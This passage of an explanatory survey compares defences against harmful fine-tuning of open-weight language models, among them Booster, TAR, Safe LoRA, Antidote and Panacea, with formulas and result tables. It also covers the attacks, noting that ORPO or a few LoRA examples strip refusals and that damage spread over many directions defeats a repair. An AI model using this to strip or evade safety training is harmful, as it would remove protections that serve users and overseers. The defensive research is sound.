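The RepNoise paper also claims that the method defends against benign fine-tuning. But after training on Alpaca, an everyday dataset, the hardened model's harm rating rose from 1.16 to 2.13 on a five-point scale, more than the undefended model's rise from 1.02 to 1.68. A customer like the insurer, whose data contains no harmful examples, might be no safer with this kind of hardening.

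### Rehearsing the attack

Booster and TAR both run harmful training on the model while it is still in the provider's hands. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step. They had noticed that each step on harmful data sharply lowers the model's loss on such data, whereas a step on film reviews slightly raises it. Booster, published in September 2024, tries to make the first kind of step less productive:

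$$\min_{w}\ f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\Big(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\Big)\right)$$

Here $f(w)$ is the loss on safety examples, not harmfulness as before, and $h(w)$ is the loss on harmful requests with compliant answers. The expression inside the second $h$ gives the weights after one harmful step of length $\alpha$. The large bracket is the drop in harmful loss from that step, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise it.

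The exact gradient of this penalty requires second derivatives, which are very expensive for a large model. Booster ignores them and updates the weights, with learning rate $\eta$, as follows:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\nabla f(w_t) + \lambda\Big(\nabla h(w_t) - \nabla h\Big(w_t-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w_t)}{\|\nabla h(w_t)\|}\Big)\Big)\right)$$

Here is one update with invented numbers. The model has two weights, $w=(1, 2)$, and its harmful loss is 4.00. The settings are $\alpha=0.1$, $\lambda=5$ and $\eta=0.01$.

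1. On a batch of safety examples, the gradient $\nabla f$ is $(-1, 1)$.
2. On a batch of harmful examples, the gradient $\nabla h$ is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. A harmful step of length 0.1 would move the weights by $-0.1\times(0.6, 0.8)$, to $(0.94, 1.92)$.
3. At those new weights the harmful loss is 3.52 and its gradient is $(2.6, 3.8)$. The step lowered the loss by 0.48, so the penalty is $5\times0.48=2.4$.
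4. The difference between the two harmful gradients is $(0.4, 0.2)$. Multiplied by 5 and added to the safety gradient, it gives $(2,1)+(-1,1)=(1,2)$.
5. Booster returns to the original weights and subtracts $0.01\times(1,2)$, which leaves $(0.99, 1.98)$.

If the harmful loss keeps the same curvature, a harmful step from the new weights would lower it by about 0.47 instead of 0.48. Thousands of such updates can make harmful training much slower. The harmful loss itself fell to about 3.89 in this example, because the penalty applies only to the size of the drop. A model whose harmful loss would fall from 3.0 to 2.9 in one step gets a smaller penalty than one whose loss would fall from 6.0 to 5.0, even though it starts closer to giving harmful answers. In the real experiments, the Booster model also began fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the ordinary model, but its loss then fell more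 slowly. The first term, $f(w)$, has to keep the model refusing.

Huang and colleagues compared Booster with the two earlier methods on Llama-2-7B, using 1,000 fine-tuning examples that were a mix of film reviews and harmful data. The middle columns give the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Safety training | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Hours of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
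| Ordinary | 1.3 | 33.7 | 61.7 | 0.54 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 28.3 | 55.2 | 1.06 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 32.1 | 55.5 | 2.69 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.86 |

Accuracy on the reviews was about 93% in every row at a harmful fraction of 10%. Booster's advantage was much smaller when the harmless data consisted of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, where it reduced unsafe answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%. Booster worked about as well with 50 harmful examples as with 5,000, but 20 were too few. It was also sensitive to the length of the simulated step. With $\alpha=0.5$ instead of 0.1, the model gave unsafe answers to 72.4% of prompts, far more than with no defence.

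RepNoise's result in the table is hard to reconcile with its success in the original paper. One difference is that, in their main test, Rosati and colleagues hardened the model on the same harmful examples they later used to attack it. This overlap can't fully explain the discrepancy, because RepNoise also did well when they split the data and attacked with the unseen half. The two teams also used different versions of Llama-2 and different training settings.

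A real attacker takes many steps, and TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates a whole attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published it in August 2024, a month before Booster. They begin by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

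where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is what those weights become after a fine-tuning attack drawn from a collection $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ measures how unsafe the attacked model is on a separate dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over attacks. The two $\lambda$ values balance safety after an attack against general ability, which the second loss protects:

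$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x}\Big(\ell(x)+\big\|s(x)-s_0(x)\big\|^2\Big)$$

The sum runs over $M$ harmless texts $x$ from $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$. Here $\ell(x)$ is the normal language-modelling loss, $s(x)$ is the model's internal state when it processes $x$, and $s_0(x)$ is its internal state for the same text just after it received the ordinary safeguard. The squared distance between the two states penalises changes in how the model processes harmless text.

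In each round, TAR copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, and computes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ at several points along the way. It then applies the average of those gradients to the weights from before the attack. This is another shortcut, because it assumes the attack would change the weights in exactly the same way from any starting point. The main experiments ran 750 rounds, or about 48,000 steps of simulated attack.

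For dangerous knowledge, TAR chooses $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ to maximise entropy, so that the model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words after an attack. For refusals, it uses a loss that rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximising the attacker's own loss instead, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but it quickly came down again. A similar objective made Huang and colleagues' model repeat a single word whatever the prompt, which is why Booster penalises the drop in loss instead.

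TAR worked much better on knowledge than on refusals. The researchers hardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct against relearning hazardous biology and ran 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps of full fine-tuning. After the attacks, the hardened model averaged 35.2% on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for this knowledge, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model, 61.3% for the best competing method and 25% for guessing. Hardening also reduced the model's general ability, lowering its accuracy on unrelated exam questions from 67.3% to 54.7%.

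TAR is a poor choice for a provider whose main worry is losing refusals. In the refusal experiment, the average attack success rate after five fine-tuning attacks was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. The test prompts included jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around refusals. Before any fine-tuning, TAR had raised the jailbreak success rate from 14.7% to 31.4%. It also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

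### The case for hardening

The provider only has to harden a model once. In the comparison above, Booster added 1.32 hours to safety training and nothing to each later fine-tuning job. Over a million jobs, that averages about 0.005 seconds per job. Huang and colleagues contrast this with Lisa, a training-time defence that adds overhead to every job, although in their measurements that overhead was about 5 GB of memory and no extra time. GradShield has to repeat its scoring and retraining for every upload that fails the safety test.

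Hardening also requires no access to the customer's data, so a provider that relies on it never has to read or score the insurer's letters, which may contain medical and financial details. The method doesn't depend on recognising harmful examples, so it doesn't matter whether an attacker has disguised them to look innocent.

The strongest argument for hardening a model beforehand is that the protection stays in the weights when someone downloads or steals them. Even imperfect protection is useful, because if an attack takes thousands of updates instead of five, some attackers will give up or run out of money. Tamirisa and colleagues present TAR as a defense that raises attackers' costs but can eventually be circumvented.

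Any loss of ability from hardening affects everyone who uses the model, including the many who will never fine-tune it, and the provider has to harden each new model again. When TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model also tends to lose its general ability, so an honest customer, such as a biology company whose data happened to overlap with the restricted material, could end up with a broken model.

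### When the real attack differs from the simulated one

A defender who hardens a model has to guess what the attacker will do and build that guess into the training. Vaccine assumes that the drift will be no larger than $\rho$. RepNoise and Booster need harmful examples similar to the attacker's, and in the Booster experiments the defender's and attacker's examples came from the same source. TAR needs a collection of attacks that covers the real one.

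Rosati and colleagues tested how similar the attack examples must be to the hardening examples for RepNoise to work. They used it to harden a model on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. When they attacked the model with 100 other examples from BeaverTails, the harmfulness score was 0.06. When they attacked it with 100 of the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023, which are similar in kind but differ in wording and some topics, the score was 0.74, as high as with no defence. After further hardening on the remaining 230 of Qi's instructions, the score under the same attack was 0.01. RepNoise therefore generalised to new examples, and even to BeaverTails categories left out of the hardening, but not to a new source of questions.

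TAR had the same weakness with respect to the attacker's method. An early version failed against an attack that combined ordinary training with training on hazardous biology, after which the model answered 58.7% of the biology questions correctly. Once Tamirisa and colleagues added attacks of this type to the simulations, the figure fell to 29.7%. They reasonably take this as evidence that defenders can fix such weaknesses. But a provider can't fix an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so it would have to find every such weakness before release. None of TAR's simulated attacks used LoRA, and its resistance to LoRA attacks was uneven.

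Hardening methods appear to overfit to the attacker they are built against. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing any one of the attacker's data, learning rate or starting weights could substantially weaken the protection. The paper tested four other methods, mostly on image models, so its findings apply to Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster and TAR only by analogy.

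The amount of harmful data matters as well as its kind. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the benefits of methods like Vaccine shrink as the harmful fraction grows, and suggests that hardening methods may share this limit. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a newer method, BECON, and concludes that it slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, with a clear trade-off between resistance and general performance. This is weak resistance under the Rosati conditions, and its value depends on how much training the attacker can do.

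## How can safety be restored after fine-tuning?

Suppose the insurer's fine-tuned model fails the provider's safety test. Going back to the original model would lose the letter sorting the insurer paid for, so a repair has to remove the harm and keep the new skill. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes its own repair method, describes merging the damaged weights with others as one dominant approach.

### Safe LoRA: projecting the update

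Developers of open-weight models often publish both a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version, which has had instruction and safety training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, treat the difference between the two as a direction that leads towards safety. For each weight matrix that LoRA has changed, they subtract the base weights from the chat weights to get an alignment matrix, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$. They then compute

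$$\hat C = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}, \qquad s = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat C\,\Delta W\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|\ \|\hat C\,\Delta W\|}$$

Multiplying the LoRA update $\Delta W$ by $\hat C$ keeps the part that lies in the space spanned by the columns of $V$ and discards the rest. The similarity $s$ is close to 1 if the update already lies mostly in that space. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, Safe LoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $\hat C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise, it leaves the update unchanged, because projecting it could remove some of what the model learned from the customer's data.

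Take a matrix with one column and two rows, where $V=(0.3,\,0.4)$ and fine-tuning has added $\Delta W=(0.5,\,-0.25)$.

1. $V^{\top}V = 0.09+0.16 = 0.25$, so $\hat C$ has the rows $(0.36,\,0.48)$ and $(0.48,\,0.64)$.
2. The projected update is $\hat C\,\Delta W = (0.18-0.12,\ 0.24-0.16) = (0.06,\,0.08)$, which points the same way as $V$.
3. The inner product of the two updates is $0.03-0.02=0.01$ and their lengths are 0.559 and 0.1, so $s\approx0.18$.
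4. With $\tau=0.35$, the update has strayed too far, and $(0.06,\,0.08)$ replaces it.

By default, Hsu and colleagues use a shortcut, $C = VV^{\top}/\|V\|$, which is about 250 times faster to compute. In this example it gives $(0.03,\,0.04)$, which has the right direction but half the length. The shortcut is not a true projection, and it shrinks the update whenever $V$ is small. With the exact formula, if $V$ is square and invertible, as the difference between two large weight matrices usually is, $\hat C$ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues still got good results with the exact formula, perhaps because of rounding errors in the inversion.

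Safe LoRA might then work mainly by making the update smaller. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, comparing a similar projection with a control that only shrank the update to a matching size. The projection worked better than the control after ordinary attacks, so the direction of $V$ seems to carry some useful information.

In the most realistic test in the Safe LoRA paper, the fine-tuning data contained 1,000 dialogues with summaries and 100 harmful examples, so about 9% of it was harmful. GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and the summary score measured word overlap with reference summaries.

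| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harm rating | Attack success rate | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.06 | 3.0% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 2.63 | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| Repaired with Safe LoRA | 1.30 | 8.8% | 49.8% |

Safe LoRA did this by projecting only about 11% of the adapted matrices. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had to project about 35%, and the attack success rate fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on Alpaca, which contains no harmful examples, Safe LoRA cut its attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%.

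Hsu and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on only 100 harmful examples and then projected every adapted matrix. The harm rating fell from 4.66 to 1.055, and the score on a conversation test returned to 6.34. The original model scored 1.058 and 6.31, so the repair had more or less recreated it. That is a good outcome when the data taught nothing of value, but it is weak evidence that the method can remove harmful behavior while keeping useful skills learned in fine-tuning.

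### Antidote: removing weights

Pruning normally means deleting a model's least important weights to make it smaller. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, do the reverse and delete the weights that matter most when the model processes harmful text. They borrow a standard importance score from the pruning literature:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{X\in\mathcal D} |w_j|\cdot\|X_j\|_2, \qquad \tilde w = (1-m)\odot w$$

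Here $w_j$ is one weight in the fine-tuned model, $X_j$ is the input that this weight multiplies when the model reads example $X$, and $\mathcal D$ is a set of harmful requests with compliant answers. A weight of $-0.5$ whose input has length 4 scores 2, so it ranks above a weight of 1.5 whose input has length 1. The mask $m$ is 1 for the top-scoring share $\alpha$ of weights and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the weights by $1-m$, element by element, sets the top-scoring ones to zero. Antidote does this once, with no further training, which takes about two and a half minutes.

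In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model on 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest film reviews. Antidote lowered the share of unsafe answers from 79.4% to 64.6%, and accuracy on the reviews from 95.2% to 93.4%. This improved safety but fell well short of restoring it. When the data contained no harmful examples, 52.3% of answers were unsafe without Antidote and 52.9% with it. Gemma-7B improved more, with its share of unsafe answers falling from 80.9% to 59.4%. Accuracy fell more on school mathematics, where Llama-2 solved 21.9% of problems before the repair and 16.1% after it. Heavier pruning, which removed a quarter of the weights, still left 57.0% of answers unsafe and cut accuracy on the reviews to about 80%.

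Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether Antidote finds specifically harmful weights. Across four harmful fractions, the unsafe share averaged 67.4% with scores computed on harmful data and 68.5% with scores computed only on harmless data. Undefended models averaged about 79% at the same fractions in the main experiment. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from deleting weights important for text in general.

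### Panacea: a push at the end of training

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, began with an even cruder repair. They added random noise to every weight of a fine-tuned model, and the share of unsafe answers fell. More noise made the model safer but worse at its task, until at the highest level accuracy was 0.7%. Panacea looks for a change to the weights that does more to harmful behaviour and less to everything else:

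$$\max_{w}\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}\ \lambda\big(h(w+\varepsilon)-h(w)\big)-g(w)$$

In this formula, $g$ is the loss on the customer's data, $h$ is the loss on a separate set of harmful examples, $\varepsilon$ is the change to the weights (the "perturbation"), $\rho$ limits its length, and $\lambda$ sets how much the harmful loss counts. The objective is close to Booster's with the step reversed. Panacea simulates a step that raises the harmful loss and trains the model so that this step raises it more.

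At each training step, Panacea computes the gradient of the harmful loss and sets

$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}$$

It then measures the harmful gradient again at $w+\varepsilon$ and updates the weights, using learning rate $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\Big(\lambda\big(\nabla h(w+\varepsilon)-\nabla h(w)\big)-\nabla g(w)\Big)$$

The perturbation is only a trial during training. After the last step, Panacea adds the latest $\varepsilon$ to the weights for good.

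Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics. With no defence, 45.8% of the model's answers were unsafe and its accuracy was 16.2%. Panacea reduced the unsafe share to 20.1%, with accuracy at 16.7%. When 20% of the data was harmful, Panacea reduced the unsafe share from 67.0% to 34.8%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the perturbation added to the weights after fine-tuning, because the Panacea-trained model gave 44.3% unsafe answers without it. Making $\lambda$ ten times as large lowered the unsafe share to 5.3% but also reduced accuracy to 8.7%.

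They also compared the three methods on models that already had their developers' safety training. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers, followed by accuracy on the mathematics problems.

| Repair | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2-9B-It | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 / 20.0 | 54.4 / 77.0 | 28.9 / 67.2 |
| Safe LoRA | 46.8 / 20.5 | 56.8 / 76.3 | 29.9 / 67.5 |
| Antidote | 37.3 / 20.4 | 31.0 / 76.9 | 23.3 / 59.3 |
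| Panacea | 35.7 / 17.2 | 15.6 / 80.3 | 19.8 / 66.1 |

Safe LoRA did not help here or in the GradShield experiments. The threshold may be the reason, since a value of $\tau$ that suits one fine-tuning job can leave almost every matrix unchanged in another. Panacea did best on safety, though Wang and colleagues designed it and may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods.

### Training for safety again

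The plainest repair is to give the damaged model more safety training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six training methods for this purpose, and also for breaking safety in the first place. Four of them, including LoRA, train the model to imitate a given answer. The other two are preference methods, which use a preferred and a rejected answer to each question. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from how much the training has changed the log-probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

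$$d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model now assigns to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it assigned before this training began. DPO minimises the loss $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_c)-d(y_r)]\big)$, where $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, but it does not require the model to copy the preferred answer word for word. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines a similar comparison with ordinary imitation of the preferred answer. Either method can serve an attacker, who marks the harmful answer as preferred, or a defender, who marks the safe one.

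Zhang and colleagues made four models unsafe by training them on 390 harmful questions. They then asked the models 1,900 other harmful questions and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three judge models classified it that way. "Ability" is the average score on four standard tests.

| Attack | Unsafe answers, four-model average | Unsafe answers, Gemma-2 | Ability, four-model average |
|---|---|---|---|
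| None | 28.8% | 2.2% | 74.7 |
| LoRA | 59.0% | 8.9% | 68.5 |
| DPO | 41.6% | 22.6% | 75.7 |
| ORPO | 75.4% | 79.6% | 73.6 |

ORPO was the most effective of the six methods at breaking safety, and the only one that worked well on Gemma-2. LoRA needed the least data, and seriously damaged the safety of the other three models with just 13 examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested ways to repair Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 using 950 preference examples covering 19 kinds of harm. DPO generally worked best, reducing unsafe answers the most except in models that an attacker had broken with LoRA or its memory-saving variant QLoRA. It also harmed general ability the most, with a notable drop on Llama-3.1 and little change on Gemma-2. They suggest that imitation works well for attacks because it can directly overwrite a narrow target, the stock refusal, but works less well for repair because safe answers are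 varied, and imitating a few hundred of them teaches their wording more than the preference behind them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Repair can also make a model less safe. This happened when Gemma-2 was given further safety training with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO after an attack that had barely affected it. A provider should therefore test a model first and repair it only if it fails. In five rounds of attack and repair on Llama-3.1, all with ORPO, successive attacks did less damage and successive repairs restored less safety, while general ability declined modestly.

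The loss of ability may not be inevitable. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety at One Shot* that training on a single safety example fully restored safety in five models without making them less useful, however many harmful examples the attack had used. They attribute this to the safety gradient lying in a small number of directions. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples undid the damage from 100 Alpaca examples. A repair with 950 examples and five passes may be much more training than most models need.

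### The case for repair

The strongest argument for repair is that the provider doesn't have to predict the attack. Whatever the customer uploaded, and however well an attacker disguised it, the provider can test and change the resulting weights. Hardening lacks this advantage, as RepNoise's failure against a new source of harmful questions showed. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, taking the harmful examples in the customer's data from a different collection than the defender's. When 5% of the customer's data was harmful, the unsafe share was 74.6% with no defence, 61.7% with RepNoise and 11.7% with Panacea. At 10%, however, Panacea's figure rose to 41.7%.

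Huang and colleagues similarly argue that a step taken after training, such as Antidote, should not depend on the learning rate or number of passes over the data. Repair also works on models that the defender didn't train. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a public site can't filter its training data or harden the model it was built from, but it can give the model more safety training before using it. Panacea can't be used this way because it has to run as part of the fine-tuning job.

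Repair can also take little compute. *Q-realign* (2026) builds it into quantization, the routine step of storing a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller hardware. The method restored the safety of a 7-billion-parameter model in under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

### Can a repair reach the damage?

A repair that edits particular layers or directions will work only if the damage is in those layers or directions. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight models on 100 harmful examples. They then copied the original model's internal state into the damaged model, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusals came back. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 15. They repeated the attack with layers 0 to 17 frozen, so that training could change only the layers above. The model still lost almost all its refusals, and they now came back at layer 27 or 28.

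Freezing layers is a training-time defence, but the result also matters for repair. Fine-tuning can remove refusals by changing different layers, depending on which weights it is free to change, so a provider can't rely on repairing a fixed list of layers. Similarly, *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning still succeeded when the update to each weight matrix could respond to only one random direction in the matrix's input. Blocking a few known harmful directions therefore leaves many others that fine-tuning can use.

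Repair has an advantage over freezing here because it can be based on the update that training actually produced. Lee and colleagues split each matrix's update into components, called singular directions, and deleted the two largest. After short LoRA runs on the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different words, this restored the refusal rate to 76–100% on four models. Deleting two random directions never raised it above 26%.

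The repair was less reliable after other kinds of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, it initially restored 99% of the original refusal rate, but only 74% when LoRA also adapted the matrices outside attention, and 35% after eight passes through the data instead of three. Neither change was intended to defeat the repair. An attacker who knows the method can make it even less effective by spreading the damage over more directions than the repair removes.

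Deleting four directions worked in every test on mixed data, but the provider would not know in advance how many to delete. Lee and colleagues built a detector for unusual patterns in the update, and it flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs. It is also hard to judge how much of the benefit of fine-tuning the customer would lose. When they deleted just enough directions to restore refusals, the model kept 98% of its improvement in the probability it assigned to the correct answers. It kept only 28% of its improvement in how closely its own answers matched the correct ones, which is the measure the insurer would care about.

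Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether any such edit can separate harm from usefulness. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful, then kept only the part of the update that lay along the main directions of the alignment matrix. On Qwen2.5-3B, keeping half of the directions gave these results:

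| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics accuracy | Harm rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 61% | 1.47 |
| Full update | 73% | 1.99 |
| Half kept, alignment directions | 65% | 1.69 |
| Half kept, random directions | 64% | 1.57 |

Accuracy and harm fell together, and random directions gave about as good a trade-off between the two as the supposedly safe ones. The updates from harmful and useful data also overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment matrix. These results are a serious problem for the theory behind Safe LoRA, although the control experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the alignment matrix carries some information. The results also help explain why Antidote works almost as well with harmless data.

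A provider can also leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and screen prompts instead, which avoids having to find the damaged weights. *HyperSafe* (2026) records how fine-tuning has changed a model's internal activity and uses this to generate a small safety classifier for that model. Prompts that the classifier flags as harmful get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest. In tests on versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy changed by at most 1% on average. However, the model itself is still unsafe, so the protection lasts only while the classifier is running.

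### Is there a safe model to return to?

Safe LoRA needs both a safe and an unsafe version of the model. The unsafe version is easy to obtain, because the base model can serve as one. Hsu and colleagues found that when the base model isn't available, fine-tuning the chat model on a few harmful examples produces a substitute that works about as well. A safe version is harder to replace. A provider that did the original safety training has one, but a company that downloads a model of unknown origin may not.

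Even with a reference, a repair that aims to restore a model's original behaviour will also restore the faults in that behaviour. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 53% of the test questions in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* before anyone attacked it. Hsu and colleagues likewise had to project more matrices in Llama-3, which they attribute to its weaker safety training.

Further safety training does not require a safe model, because DPO uses the damaged model itself as its reference. The model learns what to refuse from the safety examples, so the range of harms they cover matters. When Zhang, Li and colleagues used 500 examples covering 10 kinds of harm instead of 950 covering 19, their first ORPO repair of Llama-3.1 reduced unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. The provider also needs a safety test that can detect the damage, and the damage is hard to detect if the model misbehaves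 only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger.

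## Which defence does best when all face the same attack?

Safe LoRA sharply cut attack success in the paper that introduced it but made almost no difference in the Panacea experiments. The two teams used different models, data and settings, so their results can't settle how good the method is. Such differences in testing are common. When Hossain and colleagues built the SafeTuneBed toolkit, they looked at 24 defences from the previous year and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence shared.

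In each of four studies from 2025 and 2026, including SafeTuneBed, several defences face the same attack. The studies rank the defences differently, and none compares a true data filter with both a hardened model and a repair method.

### Lisa and Vaccine in SafeTuneBed

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on seven datasets, including film reviews, school mathematics, Alpaca and Dolly. Each had a clean version and versions in which 5% or 30% of the examples were harmful ones from BeaverTails. The researchers compared undefended fine-tuning with Vaccine, which hardens the model beforehand, and with Lisa, a training-time defence.

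Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", comes from the team behind Vaccine. It alternates between the customer's data and a stock of safety examples, for instance with 90 updates on the first and then 10 on the second. Ten updates might not undo the damage from ninety, so Lisa also penalises each phase for moving the weights far from where the other phase left them:

$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\ f(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\ g(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-\tilde w_{t+1}\|^2$$

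Here $f$ is the loss on safety examples, $g$ is the loss on the customer's data, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, each phase stops after its fixed number of updates, so it doesn't reach the exact minimum.

The result depends heavily on $\rho$. Suppose a model has one weight, the safety phase leaves it at 1, and the customer's loss, $(w-3)^2/2$, is lowest at 3. The customer phase ends at $w=(3+\rho)/(1+\rho)$. With $\rho=0.01$ that is 2.98, so the penalty has almost no effect. With $\rho=1$ it is 2, and with $\rho=10$ it is 1.18, which keeps the model close to its safe state but severely limits how much of the task it can learn.

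Lisa was the most effective defence under the heavier attack. With 30% harmful data mixed into Alpaca, attack success was 38.5% for both the undefended model and the Vaccine model, and 18.6% for Lisa. Average harm ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.53 without a defence, 3.28 with Vaccine and 2.01 with Lisa. The gap was smaller on some other datasets, where attack success reached over 62% without a defence and 49% with Lisa. Vaccine limited the damage when 5% of the data was harmful, but lost most of its advantage at 30%. MMLU scores stayed at about 44–46% throughout, so Lisa did not reduce harm by making the model much less capable.

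The ranking changed on clean data. Attack success was between 12% and 25% for the undefended and Vaccine models but reached 39% for Lisa. Lisa might have made the model less safe for a customer like the insurer, whose letters were harmless.

Vaccine may have been at a disadvantage in this test because Hossain and colleagues set its shift length to 0.1, and the smaller the shift, the closer Vaccine comes to ordinary safety training. They also list Safe LoRA among the methods they tested, but give no scores for it in their account of the results. The reported comparison therefore covers only one hardening method and one training-time defence.

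### When the provider has the wrong harmful examples

Researchers often take the defender's and the attacker's harmful examples from the same dataset, as in the Booster experiments. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead gave the defender 5,000 harmful requests from one dataset and took the harmful examples in the attacker's upload from another, BeaverTails. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, a mix of school mathematics and harmful data, and used a moderation model to count the unsafe answers.

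Their own defence, Buffer-and-Reinforce, makes the model unsafe on purpose during fine-tuning:

1. Before any customer arrives, the provider trains a small LoRA module that makes the model comply with harmful requests.
2. During the job, the provider attaches this module, keeps it frozen and trains a second LoRA module on the customer's data. The model already gives harmful answers, so its loss on harmful examples is low and they produce only weak gradients. The customer's module then learns little from them.
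3. Afterwards, the provider removes the harmful module and merges in a third one, trained earlier to bring refusals back. Before merging, it removes a small part of this safety module that overlaps with what the customer's module learned.

The next table gives the percentage of unsafe answers at four fractions of harmful data, averaged over three runs. LDIFS is a training-time defence that penalises the model for representing text differently from the original model. Before fine-tuning, the model gave 19.2% unsafe answers and solved 62.8% of the mathematics problems.

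| Defence | No harmful data | 10% | 50% | 100% | Mathematics accuracy at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| 100 safety examples mixed in | 7.9 | 19.6 | 66.3 | 74.0 | 69.4 |
| Lisa (training-time) | 14.7 | 29.9 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| LDIFS (training-time) | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 74.1 |
| Safe LoRA (repair) | 20.0 | 26.6 | 41.6 | 53.2 | 73.3 |
| Antidote (repair) | 22.2 | 27.2 | 49.8 | 58.1 | 75.0 |
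| Panacea (repair) | 19.9 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 76.6 |

When the customer's data was clean, the simplest defence, mixing in 100 safety examples, did as well as any. It left 7.9% of answers unsafe, well below the original model's rate, but its protection faded quickly as the harmful fraction of the data rose. All three repair methods helped at every harmful fraction, but their ranking is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. At a harmful fraction of 50%, the standard deviation over the three runs was about 20 percentage points for Antidote and 22 for Panacea.

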